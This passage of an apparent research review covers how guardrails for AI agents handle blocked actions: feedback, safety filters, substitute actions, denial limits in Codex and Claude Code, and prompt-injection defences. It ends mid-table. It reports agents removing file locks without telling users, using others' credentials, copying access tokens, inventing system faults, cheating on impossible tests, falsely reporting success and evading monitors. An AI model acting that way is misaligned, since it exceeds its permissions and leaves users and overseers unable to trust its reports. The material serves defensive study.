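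Revision could do little to help because the agents attempted only 31 revisions. The check prevented roughly a quarter of the unsafe calls, and feedback can't improve a call that the check has allowed. In the retry model, r was about 0.27, compared with more than 0.9 for TS-Guard on ASB.

None of the 31 revisions replaced the blocked call with a different unsafe one. This is encouraging, but with only 31 revisions, the true rate could be as high as about 11%. The measure also does not count agents that repeated the same unsafe call.

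The results differed widely between models. With revision, Gemini's unsafe rate fell from 9.6% without a guardrail to 4.0%. GPT-5.3's rate fell from 16.8% to 14.0%, which was slightly higher than with the check alone. Claude did best with the check that looked only at its text, which reduced its rate from 8.0% to 2.4%. Verma and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency to refuse in words when it also declines to act.

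Task completion fell little or not at all across the four conditions. The paper's text reports rates of 70% to 71%, while a figure caption gives 34% to 38% with no explanation for the difference. Because so few calls were blocked, the experiment provides little evidence about how well agents finish their work after a denial. Verma and colleagues used their own software, RAIL Guard, as the guardrail, and they also develop it as a product.

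### What an extra completed task costs

Feedback is useful mainly because it helps agents complete more tasks. In each comparison in *ToolSafe*, feedback was slightly less safe than aborting, and RAIL Guard found no clear safety benefit from adding revision to a check. TRIAD made agents much safer than they were without a guardrail, but the more conservative guardrails in the same loop stopped even more attacks on average.

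Dividing the additional completed tasks by the additional successful attacks gives a rough measure of the trade-off. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed about 100 more tasks with feedback than with an abort for each additional successful attack. In the other five *ToolSafe* comparisons, the ratio ranged from about 3 to 17. For Tri-Guard compared with its untrained base model, it was about 9. These ratios are imprecise, especially in *ToolSafe*, because their denominators, the differences in attack success, are very small.

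Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on what an attack can do. Nine additional calendar summaries would not make up for one stolen payment, but they might outweigh one unwanted meeting invitation. The ratio for attacked tasks doesn't depend on how common attacks are, because both the extra completions and the extra successful attacks come from those tasks. In ordinary use, feedback also lets an agent recover from a false alarm, whereas an abort would have made the task fail.

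There is less evidence about ordinary accidents. *ToolSafe* and TRIAD tested injected instructions and malicious requests, where what the agent is about to do usually differs clearly from what the user wants. An accident can begin with a reasonable attempt at the user's own task, which makes it harder to detect and correct. In the desktop tests by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, feedback and retries made little difference.

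The age of the agents also limits these results. *ToolSafe* used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B, both from 2024, and nobody has repeated its comparison of aborting and giving feedback on current models. TRIAD's agents are newer, but most are from 2025. Its results suggest that feedback may add less completed work as agents get better at ignoring injected instructions. Under indirect injection, GPT-5.1 completed 70.4% of tasks without a guardrail and 72.8% with Tri-Guard, while attack success fell from 27.4% to 11.4%. With TS-Guard in the same loop, attack success fell to 3.5%, but the agent completed only 52.3% of tasks. For an agent like this, good guidance mainly preserves work that a more cautious guardrail would prevent.

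## Running a safe action in place of the unsafe one

A safeguard can also select a safe action and carry it out itself, instead of giving the agent guidance and leaving it to choose the next action. This doesn't rely on the agent to follow the guidance, but the safeguard must be able to identify a safe action as well as an unsafe one.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach because doing nothing can be dangerous. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle and a guardrail blocks its next command, the car keeps moving and crashes. In their driving simulation, the car travels five metres between decisions. Blocking a file deletion, by contrast, leaves the files as they were, so the agent can try another action.

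### Safety filters

Control engineers have long handled this problem with safety filters. A safety filter has a monitor that predicts whether a proposed action will make disaster unavoidable, a fallback policy (a rule for choosing actions) that can steer away from disaster, and a rule for switching between the agent and the fallback.

The monitor has to detect danger well before a collision. In the simulation, the car moves at a constant 10 metres per second, can't brake and has a turning radius of 12 metres. Suppose it is heading straight for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 10 metres, the size of those on the test track. By geometry, it has to start turning at least 8.4 metres before the obstacle's edge. At 7 metres, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer steer clear.

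A value function captures this difference between being safe now and being able to stay safe:

V(z₀) = max_π min_{t≥0} ℓ_F(s_t)

- **F** is the failure set, meaning all the states of the world that count as failure, such as a collision.
- **s_t** is the true state of the world at time t.
- **ℓ_F(s_t)** is the failure margin, the distance from that state to failure. It is negative inside the failure set.
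- **z₀** is the agent's internal representation of the situation at the start, built from what it has read and done.
- **π** is a policy.

The minimum is the smallest margin a policy would have at any point in the future, and the maximum is taken over policies, so V is the largest value that this smallest margin can have. If the best possible driving would clear everything by 2 metres, V is 2. For the car 7 metres from the obstacle, the margin is still positive but V is already negative. Pandya and colleagues call the set of situations where V ≥ 0 the safe set, Ω*, and failure is unavoidable from anywhere outside it.

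To score one proposed action, a, the monitor uses

Q(z, a) = min{ℓ_F(s₊), E[V(z₊)]},

where z is the agent's current representation, s₊ and z₊ are the state and the representation after the action, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Q is the smaller of the margin just after the action and the expected best margin from then on. The fallback policy, π_safe, picks the action with the highest Q. The monitor's score, Δ, is simply Q for the agent's proposal, and the switching rule, φ, is

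φ = 1_{Δ>0} · π_task + 1_{Δ≤0} · π_safe.

Here π_task is the agent's own policy, and each indicator 1 is one when its condition holds and zero otherwise. The filter runs the agent's action if that action leaves a way to stay safe, and the fallback's action if it doesn't. With exact scores, the filter would step in only when necessary.

Exact scores can't be computed for an agent that perceives the world through text, so Pandya and colleagues approximated them with reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, on the margins that resulted from its actions in a simulator. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card for driving and 150 hours for a shopping task. The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, needs no access to the internals of the agent it protects.

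### Driving and shopping tests

In the first driving test, the car had to pass two obstacles without leaving the road. Each policy steered for the whole run, which shows how well it would work as a fallback.

| What steered the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained on a language model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
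| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained on the ideal policy's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Ideal policy, given the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |

The two other trained versions of Llama learned in the same way but from different teachers, and their success rates differ by 37.5 points. A language model's judgment of whether a turn is safe was a poor substitute for testing the turn in the simulator. Newer models would probably drive better than GPT-5 did with minimal reasoning.

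ReGuard's monitor was weaker than its steering. It approved 44% of the actions from which its own fallback then failed to recover, because it overestimated how well the fallback would do. It wrongly rejected only 1% of the actions from which the ideal policy could have recovered. GPT-5 wrongly rejected 94% of them, so as a monitor it would have triggered the fallback almost constantly.

Pandya and colleagues then used the switching rule to protect three Llama agents. ReGuard produced the highest success rate for all three. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, which they had retrained on driving data. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it detected danger, which can't happen in a real car. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected agents.

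Giving LlamaGuard a fallback policy barely helped, even when that policy drove almost as well as the ideal one. LlamaGuard had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. The car 7 metres from the obstacle can drive straight ahead for one more step and still have 2 metres to spare, so such a monitor would approve that step. By the time it flags an action, the fallback policy has no room to turn the car.

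In another test, a language model played a human driver who kept control of the car, and the guardrail could only give advice. The researchers supplied the correct steering choice, so the test mostly measured whether a warning could persuade the driver. Advice cut the driver's failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver would listen only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell much less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. A fallback that acts directly avoids this problem because it doesn't have to persuade the driver.

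The shopping test is much weaker evidence. An agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while three small Llama models each succeeded with four or five. Success required only a total under $50, so a cart would have counted even if the agent had removed the one item the user came to buy.

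### When stopping is safe

Many software tasks, unlike the car, can be stopped safely. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a safety filter that relies on being able to stop safely. Its fallback is a single action, HALT, which ends the run and hands control to a person.

Baheri and Wei tested their filter in a simulated file system where an agent had to obtain confirmation before changing a production file. The filter reduces the situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has confirmation and whether it has permission to write. For each combination of facts, it lists the actions that may run. They calculated these lists from logs of 4,000 normal runs, so they didn't need a simulator or examples of harm. The filter treats actions that the logs don't cover as uncertain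 and forbids those that could lead to harm.

Six language-model agents and one scripted agent each completed 150 runs. Without the filter, the share of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7% across agents. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. For any one agent, zero unsafe runs in 150 is still compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 2%.

The filter can replace a forbidden action with HALT at once, or it can block the action, ask the agent again and halt only at the fourth consecutive block. The language models ran under the second rule. Qwen2.5-3B completed 3.3% of its tasks without the filter and 38.7% with it. It tended to raise its permissions before getting confirmation, and after a block it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. An immediate HALT would have ended those runs. Halting kept Qwen2.5-1.5B safe but did not help it complete the task. In one configuration,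 it began every run with a forbidden action and ended every run in a safe halt, with the task unfinished.

These results suggest saving immediate substitution for cases where waiting does harm, and denying the action otherwise.

Baheri and Wei also prove a bound on the probability of harm that holds for any agent behind the filter, so a developer can replace the model without recalculating the bound. They assume that the chosen facts capture everything relevant to what happens next, that the engineer has listed every possible result of each action, and that stopping is always possible and safe. Engineers can check the first assumption against logs but can't prove it. When Baheri and Wei deliberately left out the fact about confirmation, their statistical test detected the problem in four of the seven cases it could examine.

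### Replacement commands in office and coding tools

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes safety filters that change a command just enough to keep a machine in its safe region, instead of switching to a separate policy. If u_nom is the original command, the filter runs the safe command u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖², the squared distance between them. This makes sense for a steering angle, where 10 degrees is close to 12. But two shell commands can differ by one character and have completely different effects, so the nearest safe command may have nothing to do with what the user wanted.

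Software tools therefore mostly rely on replacements that someone has written in advance. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, requires these systems to be able to modify an action, as well as allow it, deny it, defer it or ask for further authorisation. In *AgentSpec*, a rule can run a predefined action when its conditions hold. The main results are strong, including full compliance with traffic laws in tests of self-driving software, but they don't measure the effect of replacement separately from that of the language's other interventions.

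Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* gives a working example of substitution. Whenever an agent tries to write a file, a short script changes the destination to a folder inside a sandbox. The write then goes ahead, and the tool's result shows the new location. Otherwise the agent may look for the file in the original place and conclude that the write failed.

This substitute is easy to define because the same change works for every file. Replacing commands is harder. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes a guardrail with 37 rules that propose safer versions of dangerous commands. Three of its examples show how much depends on the user's purpose:

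- **Opening a web folder to changes by every account:** the suggested command lets only the owner make changes. This would break a site whose server runs under another account and has to save uploads there.
- **Printing a secret key:** the suggested command counts the settings that mention the key. This is enough to check that the key exists, but not to inspect its value.
- **Downloading a script and running it immediately:** the suggested command saves the script, displays it and then runs it. It doesn't pause between these steps, so if software made the replacement automatically, the script would run before anyone could read it.

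AgentTrust only suggests these commands and does not change its decision to block or warn, so the agent or the user must judge whether the alternative fits. Yang reports that the guardrail made the correct decision in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios. Turning the suggestions off did not change that figure, as intended, so it does not measure their quality. Yang did not test how often the suggested commands were safe or did what the user needed.

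### When the safeguard chooses badly

Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator with reliable information about outcomes, which many tasks lack, and that each guardrail enforces one fixed definition of safety. A collision is easy to define and measure, but there is no comparable measure of how close an email is to damaging a business relationship, and no standard manoeuvre for recovering from one that does.

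Substitution can still suit parts of office work. If an agent is about to publish a report that contains private names, the harm is specific and the known remedy is to delete them. No simulator is needed, because the harm happens in a single step. But a tool that deletes every name might also remove the author's name or a company name that includes its founder's. The report would then be safe to publish but possibly useless, and the agent might still say the job was done.

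A substitute action can also cause harm, even though neither the user nor the agent chose it. The technical sources discuss who makes each decision more than who is to blame. Pandya and colleagues leave it to stakeholders to specify what counts as failure. Yang advises organisations that deploy AgentTrust to keep audit logs and have people review irreversible operations, because relying on the guardrail alone could create a false sense of security. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* requires a tamper-evident record linking each action to its context, the decision and the outcome, which would help an investigator establish whether the agent or the safeguard caused the harm.

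With Anthropic's hooks, the developer decides whether a rewritten action runs automatically or goes to the user for approval first. Asking the user gives them back the chance to reject it, but adds another approval prompt. To spot a bad substitute, the user would have to compare it with what they originally wanted, which takes more attention than recognising a dangerous command.

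## What agents do after a denial

When a guardrail denies an action without replacing it, the agent chooses what to do next. It has five options for the report that contains private names.

| Response | What the agent does |
| :- | :- |
| Safer route | Removes the names and submits the new draft for checking |
| Question | Asks the user whether the names may appear |
| Giving up | Leaves the report unpublished and says so |
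| Workaround | Gets the names published by another route |
| False report | Says the report is online, or blames a fault that never happened |

An agent can combine these responses, for example by using a workaround and then leaving it out of its summary. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system that lets a developer choose how an agent handles missing permissions. The agent can ask the user for them or skip the forbidden resource, or the system can infer which permissions the agent needs and propose them to the user.

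Whether a new route is safer or just a workaround depends on why the guardrail blocked the action, and an agent that receives only an error code has to guess the reason. Suppose a guardrail stops an agent from publishing a report on a website. If the problem was the names in the report, publishing a redacted version through another tool is fine. If the problem was the website, the same step defeats the purpose of the denial.

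### Denials in Codex and Claude Code

In Codex, a separate reviewer agent can decide whether an action may leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, when the reviewer rejects an action, Codex gives the main agent the reason and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround or other indirect means. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user.

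According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode similarly returns the denial as the tool's result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not try to get around the block.

Both products also limit how many denials an agent can receive:

- **Codex** ends the current turn after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 denials in the last 50 reviews.
- **Claude Code** stops the agent after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, and returns to manual approval. If the agent is running with no user to ask, the software ends the process.

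If Codex's reviewer times out, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer sees this approval but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Why a reason makes false alarms cheaper

Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. At that rate, about 70% of tasks with 300 tool calls would have at least one false alarm, and all of those tasks would fail if every block aborted the task. Anthropic says that when the agent can continue after a block, a false alarm leads to a single retry and the agent usually finds another way to proceed.

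Knowing the reason for a denial helps an agent retry more effectively. For example, an agent that learns its upload was blocked because the destination is public can choose a private one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software around agents, warns that a bare "denied" encourages retries and workarounds. It recommends that every refusal name its source and state that the action did not run, but says this wording can only discourage workarounds, not prevent them.

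The same guide treats the number of refusals to allow before stopping as an open question. A limit has to tolerate false alarms without giving a persistent agent too many chances. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, harmless work would reach Claude Code's limit of 20 only after about 5,000 checked actions. Codex counts only recent reviews, so old false alarms don't accumulate in a long turn. But false alarms probably come in clusters, because a task that needs a sensitive tool often needs it several times. Three in a row are more likely than they would be if false alarms were independent.

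The model of retries gives a rough estimate of the chance that at least one unsafe proposal gets past the check before the limit stops the agent. The table shows this chance for an agent that never abandons its unsafe goal (q = 1), when the check catches each unsafe proposal with probability r.

| Unsafe proposals allowed | r = 0.9 | r = 0.83 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 3 | 27% | 43% |
| 10 | 65% | 84% |
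| 20 | 88% | 98% |

The limit of three applies only to consecutive denials. In Codex, any review that doesn't end in a denial resets the count, so an agent that does other work between attempts may reach only the higher limit. These figures probably overstate the risk from an agent that repeats itself, because a check that detects a danger once will usually detect it again, but they could understate the risk from an agent that switches to a kind of action the check handles badly.

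### Error rates of the automated checks

The 0.83 figure comes from Anthropic's test on real overeager actions, in which an agent pursued the user's goal but went beyond what the user had authorised. The table also lists other published error rates, including those Trębacz and colleagues report for Codex.

| Check | Test | Error | Rate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
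| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | Missed a dangerous action | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed a dangerous action | 5.7% |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | Rejected the request | 0.9% |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | Missed a dangerous action | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed a dangerous action | 0.7% |

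These rates aren't comparable between the two products, because each company used its own tests. Codex's 0.9% covers only requests to leave the sandbox. Some of the rejections may have been correct, since users often approve requests without reading them closely.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use, but it comes from only about nine missed actions in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

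Anthropic accepted some of these misses to reduce false alarms. Its check starts with a fast filter, which on its own missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. At that rate, a task with 300 tool calls would have about 25 false alarms, enough to reach the limit of 20. The same model therefore checks each flagged action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The second check cuts false alarms to 0.4% but misses more of the dangerous actions.

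Anthropic has since strengthened the check with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Because the attacks were artificial and deliberately hostile, this result doesn't show how much the 17% figure has improved.

### What Codex did next

In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, Codex continued by a safer path after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. They also report that, across OpenAI's internal deployment, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

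This result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often agents work around a denial. In the remaining cases, agents could have asked the user a question, abandoned the task or tried a workaround. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer but doesn't report how often they occur. Seven denials are also too few to show that workarounds are rare. Even if the snapshot were a random sample, seven denials without a workaround would be compatible with a true rate of about 40%. The reviewer also sees only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would miss a workaround that stayed inside.

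Denials are common enough that the missing figure matters. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial.

### Unsafe fallbacks after ordinary errors

An agent can start looking for a workaround after an ordinary failure, even if no guardrail has blocked it. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The guardrail blocked this attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

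Nothing had forbidden the original upload. The agent seems to have treated the failure as a practical problem and chosen another way to share the file, without the original restriction on who could see it. Anthropic describes similar cases. In one, an agent began searching for other credentials after a login error. In another, a safety check stopped a software deployment, and the agent tried again with the check turned off.

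*Section 4a*, which summarizes part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions. It did so most often when it lacked credentials or faced an outage.

Even when an operating system enforces restrictions, agents rarely stop early. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Under the strictest policy, the agents had limited network access, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator rights. They weren't told about these restrictions and discovered them only when an action failed. The table covers the 82 tasks that an agent could still solve within the policy.

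| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Solved the task | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Submitted a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Failed after stopping early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

Agents often repeated blocked actions. Runs that hit a network restriction averaged 10.5 blocked network requests, compared with 1.4 blocked actions in runs that hit a privilege limit.

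Davidovich and colleagues read 200 runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna attempted two tasks under the strictest policy. They attributed the extra effort almost entirely to the agent creating another route, for example by building a tool from source code when it couldn't download a finished copy. They call these routes workarounds, but most would count as safer routes in this report because the agent stayed within the enforced limits.

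When agents kept trying after a denial, their success rate on one task stayed at 84%, although the median cost nearly tripled. On the other task, the cost also tripled, but the success rate fell from 90% to 29%. Developers who want agents to recover from denials therefore have to pay for many failed attempts.

### A locked file and a stated rule

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents work around a denial. Lim and Neo cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had the agent under test continue each one. Another language model played the user and simulated the results of the agent's tool calls. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file to finish its task but received a read-only error.

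The three agents in the study tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. Kimi K3 tried six different methods in a single session. In another session, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the lock as a deliberate protection, removed it and continued for sixty messages without telling the user.

An error with no explanation is ambiguous, however. Developers often have to fix wrong file permissions, so an agent could reasonably assume the permissions were a mistake. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a rule in the project's instructions that prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions.

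| Agent | Sessions with a workaround, no stated rule | Sessions with a workaround, stated rule |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87–94 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87–94 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 87–94 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

Stating the rule had a very large effect, so most of the earlier workarounds were evidently not attempts to defy a known rule. This supports telling the agent that a denial is deliberate, as Codex and Claude Code do. However, Lim and Neo's agents were given the rule before they met the error, while a guardrail's explanation comes afterwards.

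Kimi K3's results show the limits of instructions. In one session, the model described the rule as a hard constraint and then concluded that it needed to work around the rule. In another, it began to unlock the file, then reread the rule and instead put the change in a file it was allowed to edit. Whether that edit respected the restriction depends on whether the owner wanted to protect the file itself or the program's behaviour.

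Agents were much more restrained with other people's credentials. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the service rejected the agent's own credentials while a colleague's valid ones were stored nearby. Agents used the colleague's credentials in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. These figures understate how often agents would use credentials they found, because in some sessions they never found them.

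The simulated tool results may have differed from those of a real computer, and a language model judged the agents' behaviour. A human reviewer agreed with the model's judgement in all eight locked-file cases that the reviewer could decide. This is reassuring, but the sample is small.

### False reports

GPT-5.6 Terra gave the user a misleading account by not mentioning the lock, even though it may not have said anything untrue. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for misleading behaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. It found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in around 2%, though the two groups may overlap. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

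Conflicting rules can also lead an agent to invent an excuse. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo studied this in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) after an odd result in a test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. When a user threatened that the model's connection would die, the agent replied three times with invented software errors. It started working normally again once the user offered to verify their identity.

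In the experiments that followed, GPT-4o again played a bank employee, and another model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The software blocked what the customer wanted, and the researchers gradually removed the agent's honest ways of responding. For example, they deleted the billing data, forbade the agent to step out of its role and eventually stopped it from retracting earlier claims.

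While honest responses were still available, the agent invented no system failures in 360 turns, but on 62 occasions it disclosed information it was supposed to withhold. Under stricter rules, it began to describe failures that appeared nowhere in its instructions, such as a delayed transfer between two internal databases. These inventions occurred in 6 of 8 long sessions, in 1 to 30 of the 60 turns per session.

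If the agent received the correct billing data before inventing anything, it used the data, but after three or more turns of inventing faults, it ignored the data. The researchers ran each of these tests only once, so the threshold is uncertain.

The setup partly encouraged this behaviour. The instructions allowed the agent to offer plausible explanations and hinted at inventing failures, and the strictest version included examples. Those hints weren't enough by themselves, since the agent invented nothing while it still had honest alternatives. But the study tested only one model, from 2024, and doesn't show how often current agents invent faults in normal use.

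If a guardrail blocks an action while other rules require the agent to keep helping and forbid it from mentioning its restrictions, the agent has no truthful answer that follows every rule. Designers can avoid this conflict by letting the agent say that it can't proceed.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested whether giving agents a legitimate way out reduces cheating. They altered coding tasks so that the automated tests contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass only by breaking its instructions, so every pass counted as cheating. Nobody blocked a specific action, but the agents had a goal they could not reach by permitted means, as an agent might after a denial.

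The instructions already told the agents to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, but in the harder set of tasks, the software kept returning failed work for another attempt. Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task end the run immediately by submitting a set phrase asking for human intervention.

| Model | Cheating without the exit | Cheating with the exit |
| :- | :- | :- |
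| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |

The exit had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It slightly reduced every model's performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks, presumably because agents sometimes asked for help when they could have finished.

A working exit seems to have reduced GPT-5's cheating more than the wording of its instructions did. On the same tasks, replacing looser instructions with the strict ones lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. On simpler, single-file problems, however, wording alone cut its rate from 92% to 1%. How much an exit helps therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

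Blocking individual ways of cheating was less reliable. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from cheating in other ways. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also made agents worse at the ordinary tasks.

Averaged over the models, letting agents submit repeatedly raised the share of ordinary tasks they solved from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. A guardrail that returns feedback gives agents similar extra attempts, so it makes sense to pair the feedback with a way to stop.

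*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) similarly found that explicitly allowing agents to quit in risky and ambiguous situations made them substantially safer, with little effect on helpfulness. Most agents still had what the paper calls a "compulsion to act" and needed specific instructions to overcome it. Proprietary models responded especially well to these instructions.

Codex provides this kind of exit after every denial by instructing the agent to stop and ask the user. Asking only works if someone can answer, and each question takes up the user's attention. An unattended agent needs to be able to leave the task unfinished and record why.

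### Exceeding permissions in 2026 models

Developers now report this behaviour in the system cards they publish with new models. Lim and Neo cite an example from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. A user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job running, but when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote computer to restart it.

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, never went beyond its authorised scope in a test of hard or impossible tasks with production safeguards turned off, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra still received flags for serious misaligned behaviour in that simulation, about half as many as Sol, so its perfect score on the smaller test doesn't mean the problem has disappeared.

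The 48% figure comes from situations designed to tempt the model, so it is a poor guide to how often Sol exceeded its permissions in everyday work. Rates from real use are far lower, but they depend on what researchers count. Claude Mythos Preview's rate of under 0.01% applies to single completions, and an agent may produce hundreds in one session. If sessions had 300 completions each, and each completion independently carried a 0.01% risk, about 3% of sessions would include an attempt to circumvent a restriction. That is close to Transluce's figure of around 2% for severe monitor evasion, although the two studies measured different behaviours in different models.

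OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that Astra is reliable in other settings, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Astra is also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded monitors when researchers instructed it to. Developers therefore need to compare an agent's account of what it did after a denial with its actual actions.

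## Redirection under jailbreaks and prompt injection

An agent that retries after a denial is usually trying to finish its task. But if someone is attacking the agent, each denial may also help the attacker decide what to try next. The attacker can be the user, as in a jailbreak, or an outsider, as in a prompt injection. How well redirection works depends partly on how much of the request is legitimate.

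### Contaminated, harmful and ambiguous requests

Redirection suits a contaminated task, meaning a legitimate request with an attacker's instructions mixed in. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's letter and adjust the monthly rent payment. The letter raises the rent by €100, but it also contains a planted instruction to pay a different account. The safe action is to raise the amount without changing the recipient. The agent made this change in none of five attempts when the guardrail sent only a fixed refusal message, and in four of five when the guardrail's message identified the correct payment.

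A wholly harmful request, such as one to defraud somebody, has no legitimate goal for redirection to preserve. Any substitute action would be something the user didn't ask for, and each revision gives the harmful action another chance to get through. TRIAD therefore refuses such requests outright.

Ambiguous requests are harder because the guardrail has to infer what the user wants. In another of Man and colleagues' examples, a user asks for flight and car-rental information, and an attacker adds a request for a calendar entry. The entry is harmless and easy to undo. One guardrail detected that the user had not asked for it but still allowed it, and the agent created the entry twice in five attempts. A guardrail trained to check who had authorised each action prevented the entry every time, and the agent completed the travel request in three of the five attempts.

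That guardrail had a protected copy of the user's original request, which not every system keeps. The copy doesn't help when the user is the attacker, because the original request then contains the harmful part. The guardrail has to infer the user's purpose, and a strict guardrail can seem better at this than it is. Man and colleagues ran their guardrail on three language models. The version on Qwen3-32B allowed the fewest attacks on two benchmarks that contained only harmful requests. On a third benchmark, which also had harmless tasks, agents completed 87.8% of the harmless tasks with this version and about 93% with the others. This version also allowed slightly more attacks than the others on that benchmark.

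### What a denial tells an attacker

The main objection to informative denials is that they show an attacker what the guardrail checks. If the message states which condition a payment failed to meet, the attacker knows what to fake.

In *KAIJU*, Guerin and Guerin (2026) argue for failure messages that don't reveal the cause. In their system, a language model plans the tool calls, and separate software checks and runs them. When the software blocks a call, it reports only that the step failed. The model can't distinguish a blocked call from a broken tool, so they conclude that it can't probe the safety policy. Their experiments measured speed and task completion but included no attacks, so this benefit is untested.

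Hiding the reason could also encourage workarounds. Lim and Neo's coding agents worked around a file lock far more often when they were given no explanation for it. After a failure, KAIJU uses a model to generate a replacement step, which may use a different tool. KAIJU checks every replacement, so its safety depends on how well its rules cover the alternatives. For shell commands, the rules rely partly on matching patterns in the text, which may miss an unfamiliar command with the same effect as a blocked one.

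Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, points out that even a bare denial can reveal information. For example, blocking access to a salary record can confirm that the record exists and is protected. An agent under an attacker's influence could pass this on in a message that looks harmless, and a series of denials could reveal which resources a system protects. Chinaei's defence records each denial and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. It blocked the attack in all three test scenarios, while a simpler tracking system missed all three. Chinaei acknowledges that the defence may flag harmless calls. This could obstruct recovery, because the next call after a denial is often a corrected action by an agent that isn't under attack.

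Explaining a denial can help an honest agent recover, while a retry limit restricts how much an attacker can learn. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 8 possibilities, whereas 20 can distinguish about a million. A written reason can rule out many possibilities at once, so a limit on denials protects less when each denial includes one. The limits in Claude Code and Codex also apply only to a single session or turn, so the count restarts each time an attacker opens a new session or another agent reads instructions the attacker has planted.

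The risk also depends on who can read the message. A jailbreaking user may see everything the agent reports, but an attacker who planted an instruction on a web page may never see the agent's history. Developers can reduce the leak by giving the reason to the agent but leaving it out of messages to outsiders, though a hijacked agent might still repeat it.

### A measurement of the trade-off

Man and colleagues measured how much harm explanations do when an attacker can read them. Their benchmark, FORK-World, has 474 scenarios in which an attacker interferes with a legitimate user's task. The attacker is a language model that reads every public message and can alter the user's incoming messages and the results of tool calls. An attack counts as successful if it works in any of five attempts. The agent in this comparison was Qwen3-Next-80B.

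| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
| :- | :- | :- |
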